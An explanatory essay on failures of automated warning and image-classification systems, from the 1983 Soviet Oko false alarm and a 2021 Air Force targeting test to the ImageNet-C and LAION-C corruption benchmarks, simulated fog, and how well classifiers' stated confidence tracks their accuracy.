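Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellites' control centre near Moscow. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he remembers a siren and a red screen with the word "launch", then four more alerts, after which the message changed to "missile strike". The system rated the reliability "highest", which the research institute Chatham House describes as a figure 3 on the console. Because this was a rank, nobody could check its calibration as they could for a probability such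 as "97%". A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and Petrov doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those circumstances.

Chatham House reports that Petrov first checked the readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the warning. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that sunlight caused the alarm because one satellite happened to be in line with the sun. If the others did agree, the fault may have been in the software. Either way, agreement between satellites with the same sensors and processing was weak evidence of an attack.

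Petrov also heard from operators who had registered no missiles. The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", but the Oko satellites carried telescopes, not radar. The operators were probably watching the visible-light picture, because Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov checked for visual confirmation. According to Chatham House, poor weather made that check inconclusive. If the operators could not have seen a missile anyway, their report was weak evidence against a launch.

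The ground radars were a better second source in principle, because they worked on different physics and infrared sunlight could not trigger them. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) lists the lack of a radar detection among Petrov's reasons. But a radar detects a missile only once it has risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues put the warning time at up to 15 minutes for the radars and perhaps 30 for the satellites, so in a real attack the radars would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Russia Matters gives Petrov 10 minutes to decide, so the lack of a radar detection in that time was almost no evidence either way.

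He had only what he knew from outside the satellite data to go on. Briefings had told him that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also worked on Oko's software and knew that the system had gone into service before it was ready. In terms of Bayes' theorem, a reading of five launches was much more likely if a new system had malfunctioned than if the attack was real. He telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. Thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50 and said he had never been sure.

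Most of these details, including the stated reliability, the checks and Petrov's reasoning, come from interviews he gave years later. Podvig's 2025 paper describes the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent. Other sources support the occurrence of the alarm itself. Yuri Votintsev, a former commander of the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed it in the 1990s, and a semi-official history mentions it but dates it to July. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account.

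Podvig doubts the popular conclusion that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. According to the BBC article, Petrov withheld the launch reports from his superiors, and retaliation was the standard Soviet response. Podvig says that the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, that at least three higher command levels would have assessed this one, and that the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything. Podvig's view seems better supported because it draws on what historians know of Soviet command procedures as well as on the events of that night.

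Afterwards, programmers rewrote the software to filter out reflections more effectively. In 1984 the Soviet Union also began stationing an early-warning satellite over the Atlantic, above a fixed point on the Earth. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that with two very different viewing angles, at least one satellite would always be free of glint. However, the new satellite was of the same type as the old ones, so the second angle gave no protection against a defect they shared. A March 2025 post in the *Blog archive* of Podvig's Russian nuclear forces project reported that the satellite network, by then a newer system, seemed to be down to three satellites.

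### The Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed in its news digest on 13 December. The program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. It then searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence implied 90% accuracy. He blamed the training data.

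Simpson did not cite weather as a cause. The viewpoint, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, and he did not say how much each contributed. A missile on its launcher shows its length and height from the side but its length and width from above, so the familiar outline disappears even in a perfectly sharp image. The system probably misread data that still contained enough information to identify the missiles.

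The figures are rough. Defense One doesn't give the number of images or the exact accuracy for the familiar view, saying only that it went well. Military Times described the result in 2026 as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original describes a test.

If 90% was the program's average confidence, its expected calibration error was at least 0.65, however the testers sorted the answers into bins. Having the program decline to answer whenever its confidence was 80% or lower would still have left many errors. With an average of 90%, at least half of its answers must have been above that threshold. Only a quarter of all its answers were right, so even if every right answer passed, at least half of those that passed would have been wrong.

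### How much testing can find in advance

Earlier in 2021, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had published *Known Unknowns*, a report on this kind of failure. In it, Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate, relevant and consistent with the data its developers used to build and test it. Such data are hard to get in war because conditions are harsh and changeable and an enemy may feed the sensors false information. Holland Michel concludes that failures are certain to occur but that nobody can predict which ones, hence "known unknowns".

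Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates the consequences for soldiers. If testing shows that a camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers know to watch for that mistake. But if nobody discovered in testing that an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, they have no reason to doubt its output until after the shooting. Holland Michel's own example is a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who act on that rating may have no time to check it.

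More varied training and testing could catch many of these failures. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot cited by Defense One, attributes this brittleness to training sets with too many images from one angle and too few from others. Teams that build driverless cars can collect the missing images, but armed forces find this harder because pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are scarce from most angles. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from real ones.

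The Air Force case supports this reply. A change of viewing angle is easy to think of, and the testers found the failure while the program was still experimental. But training on one kind of degradation may not help with another, as Geirhos and colleagues found with two kinds of image noise.

The 1983 alarm better supports Holland Michel's use of the word "unforeseeable" in a UNIDIR statement about autonomous systems. The Soviet designers knew about reflected sunlight. They chose a viewing angle that reduced it, and they planned for several satellites to watch the same area so that the sun would be less likely to blind them all at once. They apparently missed a particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite near the equinox. Forden thinks it may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational the year before, in which case even a year of testing under real conditions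 could have missed it. "Unforeseeable" is too strong for the general hazard of reflected sunlight, but it may be fair for the combination that set off the alarm.

### When a second source helps

When testing has missed a failure, the person who receives the output may still catch it by checking a second source. This helps more when the two sources go wrong for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose that the odds of an attack before any alarm are 1 to 10,000, and that an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as without one. After an alarm, the odds are 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Suppose also that a second system detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false report 1% of the time, independently of the first.

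| What the second system shows | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| It also reports missiles | 90% |
| It reports nothing | 1% |
| It reports nothing, but could not have seen the missiles yet | 9% |
| It also reports missiles, but always repeats the first system's errors and detections | 9% |

Petrov's radars were in the third row, and agreement from the other Oko satellites would have been close to the fourth. His most useful independent source was his knowledge of how an American attack was supposed to look. The sun could not affect that knowledge, but what he knew could have been wrong for other reasons, for instance if the United States had planned to begin with a small strike.

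American officers had a better second source of information in two earlier false alarms that Forden describes. In November 1979 someone accidentally loaded a realistic training tape into the warning computer, and screens at three command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip made the displays show two missiles, then none, then 200. Both times, officers checked the raw sensor data, which showed no attack. The errors arose in computers downstream of the sensors, so they could not have affected the raw data.

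Simpson's account of the Air Force test mentions no second source that a user could have checked. The testers could measure the 25% because they knew the right answers. An operator in the field would have had the program's label, its high confidence and perhaps the image. The image would have helped an operator who knew what missiles look like from above, since a person and a program can misread the same picture in different ways. It would help much less in thick fog, where both lack the same information.

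This also limits what a human decision can add. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, but an operator who sees only the program's label has no independent grounds for overruling it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey recommends keeping each use of AI narrow, so that operators have a good idea of what the result should look like. Petrov had grounds to doubt the missile alarm because he expected a real attack to be massive.

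A second source can also be automatic. In 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible, and attention turned to errors in the military's target databases. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a proposal to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. That failure involved outdated records rather than a misread sensor, but the check could work for either. A public map would not share a targeting camera's errors, though it could be out of date.

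## Simulated fog in image tests: ImageNet-C and LAION-C

Like the Air Force testers, researchers who study image classifiers need test images with known answers. They can make these easily by using a program to degrade photographs that people have already labelled. They then count how many the classifier still gets right. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C.

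Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They took its 50,000 validation images, which are not used for training, and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. Three kinds add noise, four blur the picture, three imitate weather (snow, frost and fog), and five are digital changes such as pixelation, lower contrast and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions because they wanted to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on, and they supplied four others for developers to tune on.

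### The recipe for the fog

The fog starts as a random cloud pattern from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard trick in computer graphics. The algorithm takes the corners of a square and sets the centre to their average plus a random amount. It fills in the midpoints of the sides in the same way, then repeats the process on smaller and smaller squares with smaller and smaller random amounts. Every photograph gets its own pattern. An adapted copy of the code in the software package yamle shows the next step, which adds the pattern to the photograph and scales the result back into range:

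I = (J + c·P) · m/(m + c)

J is the original brightness of a pixel, P is the cloud pattern at that pixel (from 0 to 1), m is the brightest value in the photograph, and c sets the severity. Writing t for m/(m + c) turns this into

I = J·t + m·P·(1 − t)

which has the same form as the standard fog model, with two changes. The atmospheric light is a patchy cloud instead of a constant, and the transmission t is a single number for the whole picture. Nothing in the code refers to distance.

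For a photograph that contains pure white, t is 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. Severities 3 and 4 have the same t, about 29%, and differ only in the cloud pattern, which has more fine detail at severity 4.

### Corruption error

Some corruptions do more damage than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E_s is the share of wrong answers at severity s, the corruption error (CE) for one kind of corruption is

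CE = (E_1 + … + E_5) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CEs. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A second measure, the relative CE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images from its errors on corrupted images, so it compares how much the two networks deteriorate.

Take fog and ResNet-50, a network from 2015. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet gets 81.9% of foggy images wrong and ResNet-50 about 54%, which gives a CE of 66%. On clean images the two networks get 43.5% and 23.9% wrong. Fog therefore adds 38 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 30 to ResNet-50's, for a relative CE of 79%. The ResNet-50 errors in this table follow from its published CEs:

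| | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80% | 104% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66% | 79% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57% | 62% |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 79% | 61% | 76.7% | 105.0% |

The main result in 2019 was that the relative mCE (bottom right) rose slightly from AlexNet to ResNet-50, even though the error on clean images nearly halved. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on damaged images mostly because they did better on all images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

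That conclusion depends a good deal on the measure. AlexNet had less accuracy to lose because it was already wrong so often on clean images. As a share of clean accuracy, AlexNet keeps 37% and ResNet-50 keeps 51%, which looks like real progress. Results also varied widely around the average. ResNet-50 held up better than AlexNet in fog but worse under JPEG compression (132%) and elastic stretching (146%). These results are old and a poor guide to the networks in use in 2026.

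### What raised the scores

Larger models already did better in the 2019 tests, where going from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 cut the mCE from 68.2% to 62.2% and the relative mCE from 88.6% to 80.1%.

More varied training data should help because hazy, blurred and badly lit pictures determine the decision boundaries in regions where clean photographs provide no examples. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, measured the effect on a related task, estimating which way each surface in a picture faces. They trained the same kind of network on one dataset and on a larger, more diverse mixture. Training on the mixture lowered the average error on ImageNet-C's corruptions by 14%.

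Wang and colleagues, by contrast, compared popular networks on several corruption tests and found that robustness did not reliably increase with the size of the network or its dataset. They judged the gains of the largest models negligible relative to the extra computation. The two findings can both be true if the variety of the data matters more than the amount.

Augmentation adds variety to the training images by altering them. One method repaints photographs in the styles of other pictures, which scrambles texture but preserves shapes, so the network has to rely more on shape. Adding such images to ResNet-50's training lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried filtering the input images. A filter that evens out contrast within small areas, combined with brief retraining, lowered the mCE to 74.5%. A noise-removal filter raised it to 82.1%, probably because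 it blurred fine detail in pictures that had no noise.

The last approach is to adapt the model while it is in use. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures to written descriptions. The method keeps a prototype for each category, roughly its typical internal representation, and updates the prototypes using the unlabelled pictures it receives. This raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.7% to 26.3%, and its accuracy in fog from 37.0% to 37.4%. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet's own labels, so these scores can't be compared directly with ResNet-50's. Another method, TDA, did better in fog, at 38.7%, but lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%. An adapting model has to learn from its own guesses, so it has little to learn from when nearly nine in ten are wrong, as CLIP's were under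 Gaussian noise.

### Training on one corruption, testing on another

Training a network on noisy images usually doesn't enable it to handle fog, and can even do harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training on Gaussian noise made networks more robust to every kind of noise and to many blurs, but less robust to fog and low contrast. The proposed explanation is based on spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail such as edges and grain and low for gradual changes from light to dark across the picture. On this account, a network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog alters.

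According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), adding random low-frequency patterns to the training also failed and made results in fog worse, because natural images consist largely of low frequencies and the added patterns badly distort them.

A single average can hide differences between corruptions. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) describes training a network on images with noise added to one patch. The network's mCE was 69.3%, the same as that of a network trained on repainted images. When the noise corruptions are excluded, the network trained on repainted images has the lower error, 69.9% compared with 71.8%. Someone choosing a network for foggy roads needs to know its error on fog specifically.

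Kar and colleagues report perhaps the most useful numbers on transfer. Training on ImageNet-C's corruptions cut their network's error on those same corruptions by 10%, but by only 3% on a new set that takes the three-dimensional layout of the scene into account. Adding some of the three-dimensional effects to the training reduced the error on both sets further. The training therefore transfers to some extent, which seems to depend on how closely the training corruptions resemble the test corruptions.

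### LAION-C

By 2025, many networks were trained on pictures gathered from the web, in collections such as LAION, one version of which holds 400 million images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such collections already contain blur, compression damage and bad weather, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only mean that the model was trained on similar images.

The LAION-C paper gives three pieces of evidence that the LAION dataset already contains images like those in ImageNet-C. Searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions quickly turned up similar pictures. Modern networks had similarly high scores on a simplified 16-category version of ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C varied widely. A standard measure of the distance between two image collections gave about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. None of this evidence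 measures how many foggy pictures a model has seen, but together the three findings make a good case.

ImageNet-C still has some use, however. Across 40 models, its rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66, which means that the two tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. If the aim is a classifier that works in fog, it hardly matters whether the model learned about fog from web images or generalised to it. But ImageNet-C can no longer measure how well a model handles unfamiliar distortions.

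For LAION-C, Li and colleagues invented six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which produced 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models on these images, and tested two general-purpose chatbot models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset.

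For comparison, 19 students sat in a darkened cabin, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had 2 more seconds to click on a category. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. Random guessing would score 6%.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-Giant | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other pictures of matching colour replace small tiles | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
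| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes redraw the picture | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Glitched: regions and colours slide sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard: squares turn lighter or darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes: hundreds of figures cover the picture | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover it | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
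| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

EVA-Giant, a large network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had the highest average. It leads ResNet-50 by 48 points here, but by only 9 on ordinary ImageNet photographs (89.8% to 81.2%).

Geirhos and colleagues showed that people beat the networks of 2018 under nearly every kind of degradation, and Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of their day "decidedly subhuman". On LAION-C, the best models mostly beat people. The best person still beat every model on mosaics and, by half a point, on glitched images, and people also did better on the strongest vertical lines. But the best models easily beat people wherever something covered the object or changed its brightness. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old, so the table understates what current general-purpose models can do.

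The human figures for each distortion come from only about six people, because each student saw just two of the six distortions. The "best person" column gives the top scorer's result for each distortion, so it doesn't describe any one person.

To test whether the distortions had destroyed the information needed to classify the images, Li and colleagues further trained one network on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, with accuracy on the sticker distortion rising from 25% to 67% and on vertical lines from 51% to 94%. The network had therefore been misclassifying images that still contained enough information to classify them correctly.

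Some of that information lay outside the object. At the highest intensity the stickers cover 92% of the object, and some models still got the category right, apparently by using the bits of background still visible (water, for example, suggests a boat). This works well in a test where every picture contains one of 16 things, but a road in fog looks much the same with or without a pedestrian, so the background would not help a car detect one.

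Li and colleagues also compared which images people and models got wrong. On a scale where 1 means the same mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the models scored at most about 0.45. Better accuracy had not led the models to make the same mistakes as people, which is encouraging for having people check a model's answers.

### Results from 2026

*SwordBench* (2026) supports the view that ImageNet-C has become easy in places. It tested 19 corruptions (the 15 standard ones and the four extras), and only Gaussian noise and shot noise, the grain seen in dim photographs, consistently lowered accuracy across different networks. The test left out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object completely.

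That result comes from a test of two concepts. Fog also lowers accuracy in the harder task of choosing among all 1,000 categories. The CLIP model in the adaptation study classified 37.0% of foggy images correctly, compared with 55.0% of images that were only made brighter. Noise reduced accuracy the most in this task too.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday editing, such as compression and changes of contrast. The edits shifted the models' internal representations enough that Liu and colleagues rate the models generally non-robust. Training on millions of compressed pictures evidently did not make them robust to compression. The edits also reduced classification accuracy.

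*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE to models that answer questions about images, with 49 corruptions and a reference model other than AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best score on one of the benchmark's two question sets, 62.9%. That score cannot be compared with ResNeXt-101's 62.2% from 2019, because an mCE is meaningful only relative to its reference model.

### How far the simulated fog resembles real fog

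In real fog with a visibility of 100 m (by the 2% convention), an object 10 m away keeps 68% of its contrast and one 50 m away keeps 14%. ImageNet-C's thickest fog leaves both at 25%. Kar and colleagues object that this fog ignores distance, and their own version uses the standard formula, with a second network estimating the distance for each pixel.

The uniform fog has a different error in close-ups, where it removes too much contrast. A dog 2 m from the camera would keep 92% of its contrast in fog with 100 m visibility, and visibility would have to drop below 6 m to cut its contrast to 25%. The match is better for a single distant object, because severity 5 removes as much contrast as 100 m fog does at 35 m. The patchy clouds add structure that an even fog bank would not have, which probably makes the test harder than the loss of contrast alone would.

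Kar and colleagues ran well-known robust networks on ImageNet pictures with their own set of corruptions, including fog that depends on distance. The general trends resembled those on ImageNet-C, but combining two augmentation methods that work well together there helped much less on the new set. ImageNet-C is therefore usually enough to identify a bad network, but it is not a safe basis for choosing between two good ones. In driving research, where distance is hard to ignore, *RESBev* (2026) uses a transmission-based scattering model for its fog instead of a cloud overlay.

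Even the version with distances is only an approximation. Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their focus blur by comparing it with blur from professional image-editing software. The errors caused by the two blurs had a correlation of 0.80. They didn't run a similar check for fog, or compare their simulated fog with photographs taken in fog.

Both kinds of simulation are also too easy because they apply the fog to a finished photograph, which reduces the camera's noise along with the scene's contrast. In the earlier example, the dark coat and the wall differ in brightness by 60, with noise of 2. At a transmission of 25%, the simulation reduces the difference to 15 and the noise to 0.5, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of about 26 after rounding to whole brightness steps. A real camera adds its noise after the fog has weakened the light, so the ratio would be 7.5. At a transmission of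 2%, the ratio is about 4 in the simulation and 0.6 in the camera. A classifier may therefore find an object in simulated fog that no program could find in real fog from a single pixel-by-pixel reading.

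## Whether stated confidence falls as images get worse

An ImageNet-C score measures how often a classifier is wrong, but not how confident it is in its wrong answers. If a classifier gets half of its foggy images wrong at 50% confidence, a car can slow down or rely on another sensor, but at 95% confidence the classifier's output gives no sign that either is needed.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the best-known test of whether confidence falls as images get worse. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They tested each network on 80 corrupted copies of its test set, made with 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions at five severities. Ideally, confidence would fall as fast as accuracy, and the expected calibration error (ECE) would stay low at every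 severity.

The researchers compared several ways of calculating confidence. The baseline was the uncorrected maximum softmax probability. Dropout runs the same image through the network 128 times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and averages the results. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, but the researchers found it hard to get working on ImageNet. The other two main methods were temperature scaling and deep ensembles.

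### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of a network that has already been through training. The engineer leaves the weights alone and runs the network on labelled images that were kept out of the training set. Before softmax, every score is divided by the same number T, the temperature:

p_i = exp(o_i/T) / [exp(o_1/T) + … + exp(o_K/T)]

A search program then picks the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall, which takes a fraction of a second. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly, and a T below 1 concentrates them. In the earlier example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 gave "person" a probability of 93.6%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and that probability falls to 73.6%. The order of the categories never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

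Temperature scaling is a simple correction that works very well on clean images. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the expected calibration error of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%, and that of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble runs several networks on each new image and averages their probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) studied this as a way to estimate uncertainty. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, each trained on the full training set from different random starting weights.

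The networks start from different weights, so they end up with different decision boundaries wherever training examples are scarce. Suppose five networks classify a foggy image, each with 90% confidence, and three choose "person" while two choose "no person". The average for "person" is 58%, so the ensemble is less confident than any single network because the networks disagree.

An ensemble helps only if its networks disagree. If all five label a bank of fog "empty road" at 97%, the ensemble does too, and their agreement is weak evidence, as it was with the Oko satellites. An ensemble of ten also needs ten times the computation of a single network to train and run.

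### What happened as severity rose

Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption became more severe, whichever method they used. The methods had similarly low expected calibration errors (ECEs) at low severity but diverged as the images got worse. The table gives the ECE across the 80 corrupted copies.

| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
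|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Variational inference | – | – | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

The ensemble did best on badly corrupted images. Having more weights doesn't alone explain its advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters per layer were no better calibrated than the originals. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

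A well-calibrated classifier can still give very little information. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so it also penalises vague answers. On ImageNet, its upper quartile was 0.914 without correction and 0.835 for the ensemble. A network that gave all 1,000 categories equal probability would score 0.999. On the worst images, the ensemble's confidence was therefore a much better guide to its accuracy than the uncorrected network's was, but its answers were only a little more useful.

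On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on clean images but held up best when the researchers rotated the digits by large angles. That ranking did not carry over to the larger image datasets. Most methods also gave confident answers when the digit classifiers received pictures of letters.

The published results pool all 16 corruptions, so they give no separate figure for fog.

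### Why a correction fitted on clean images fails

Suppose an engineer tunes a two-category network on clear images and then uses it in fog. In this invented example, the typical gap between its two scores shrinks only from 4 to 3, while its accuracy falls from 88% to 60%.

| | Clear images | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 60% |
| Confidence without correction | 98% | 95% |
| Confidence with T = 2 | 88% | 82% |
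| Temperature that would match the accuracy | 2.0 | 7.4 |

The engineer fits T = 2 on clear images, where it works perfectly. In fog, it narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy from 35 points to 22. This resembles the ImageNet results, where temperature scaling was better than no scaling but fell further behind the ensemble as the images got worse. No single temperature is right for both clear and foggy images, and the engineer can't work out the right one for fog from clear images alone.

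The motion detector with a gain of ten is an extreme case. Its log-odds in fog were 100 times too large, so its correct temperature was 1 in clear air and 100 in fog. Without the gain, no temperature would have helped, because a typical person's reading gave log-odds of −10 when the correct value was slightly above zero. Dividing by a positive temperature cannot change the sign, so temperature scaling can correct a classifier's confidence but not a misplaced decision boundary.

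Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a program that predicts clicks on advertisements, and simulated a shift by randomly replacing some of the data in each record. The program's median ECE was 0.097 without temperature scaling and 0.113 with it.

### Why confidence can grow without limit

In theory, a classifier's confidence could rise as its inputs become less like the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks whose nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

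As long as no ReLU in the network switches between these two states, the network only multiplies and adds, so every score is a linear function of the pixel values. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula. Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. The results lie along a straight ray. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and later come back into it. The ray therefore crosses a limited number of boundaries and ends up in a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score for category k is

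o_k(αx) = α·s_k + c_k

where s_k and c_k are fixed numbers. The difference between two scores is α(s_1 − s_2) + (c_1 − c_2), which grows in proportion to α unless the two slopes are exactly equal. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the probability of the category with the steepest slope approaches 100%. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) supports the first half of the argument, with a proof that trained ReLU networks of a simple kind become linear along any direction from the origin.

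For two categories whose slopes differ by 0.5 and whose constants are equal, confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. A temperature of 2 would only double the distance at which the network reaches each value. Letting the network abstain below a confidence threshold would not filter out such inputs either.

Some classifiers avoid this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all categories when the input is far from every example.

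Pixel values have a maximum, however, so αx soon stops being a valid image as α grows, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how much the problem affects images, they scaled up random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. They then clipped the values to the permitted range, and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so these images are mostly white with dark specks. They look more like a badly overexposed photograph than like fog, so the result is more relevant to glare.

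### Why outputs often drift to a constant instead

The drift that Kang and colleagues found, towards the best constant answer (for a classifier, the base rates), works in the opposite direction. They traced it through the layers of several networks. Training makes each layer's weights sensitive mainly to a few directions, the same ones that signals from training images mostly follow. The signal from an unfamiliar image lies partly in other directions, and much of that part is lost when the layer multiplies the signal by its weights. This loss repeats from layer to layer, so the network's constants come to dominate the output. When the researchers replaced the signal at a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the base rates. They also partly explain why the constants produce this output. In a simplified network with two categories, the final constant depends on the labels of the training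 examples nearest the decision boundary. If those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the constant approximates the base rates.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues make the input larger and larger. A layer that keeps only 1% of an unfamiliar signal still passes on a strong signal if the input is 10,000 times its normal size. Most of Kang and colleagues' inputs, such as sketches, rotated digits and noisy pictures, have unfamiliar patterns but stay within the normal range of pixel values.

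Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted towards its constant answer when they blurred the pictures. But when they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels drastically, its internal signals grew stronger and its output moved away from the constant, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. A corruption that resembles a feature the network uses can therefore produce a strong response.

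### What this means for a foggy image

In the standard fog model, thicker fog moves every image towards the same uniform grey. The theorem of Hein and colleagues does not apply here because it concerns inputs that move off to infinity. A ReLU network's scores change continuously with its input, so as the transmission t approaches zero, the scores for every scene must approach the scores for that grey image.

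Dense, even fog thus produces a constant output from any such network, however it was trained. Kang and colleagues add evidence about which constant to expect. Fog removes contrast, much as blur removes detail, so an output near the base rates is a reasonable guess, but they tested the mechanism with rotation and noise, not fog. An engineer can easily check a particular network by giving it plain grey images of various brightnesses and recording its outputs.

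Drift towards the base rates lowers confidence only if the categories are about equally common. The CIFAR-10 categories are equally common, so the constant answer is 10% for each. A pedestrian detector would drift towards the confident "no person, 97%" from the earlier example, so a finding that confidence falls on ImageNet-C doesn't directly apply to it. The drift also doesn't make an ordinary classifier abstain, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the standard classifiers almost never abstained, even on the strangest inputs.

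Predicting confidence is more complicated with real cameras, because they add noise and many systems stretch the contrast of a dull image. If little but noise is left in the image, stretching it produces a blotchy, high-contrast pattern instead of a grey one. Hein and colleagues tested similar images, which they made by smoothing random or scrambled pixels and stretching them to the full range of brightness. A CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on ordinary test images and 82.5% on these. Confidence fell, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but stayed far above the 10% that would be appropriate for an image without information.

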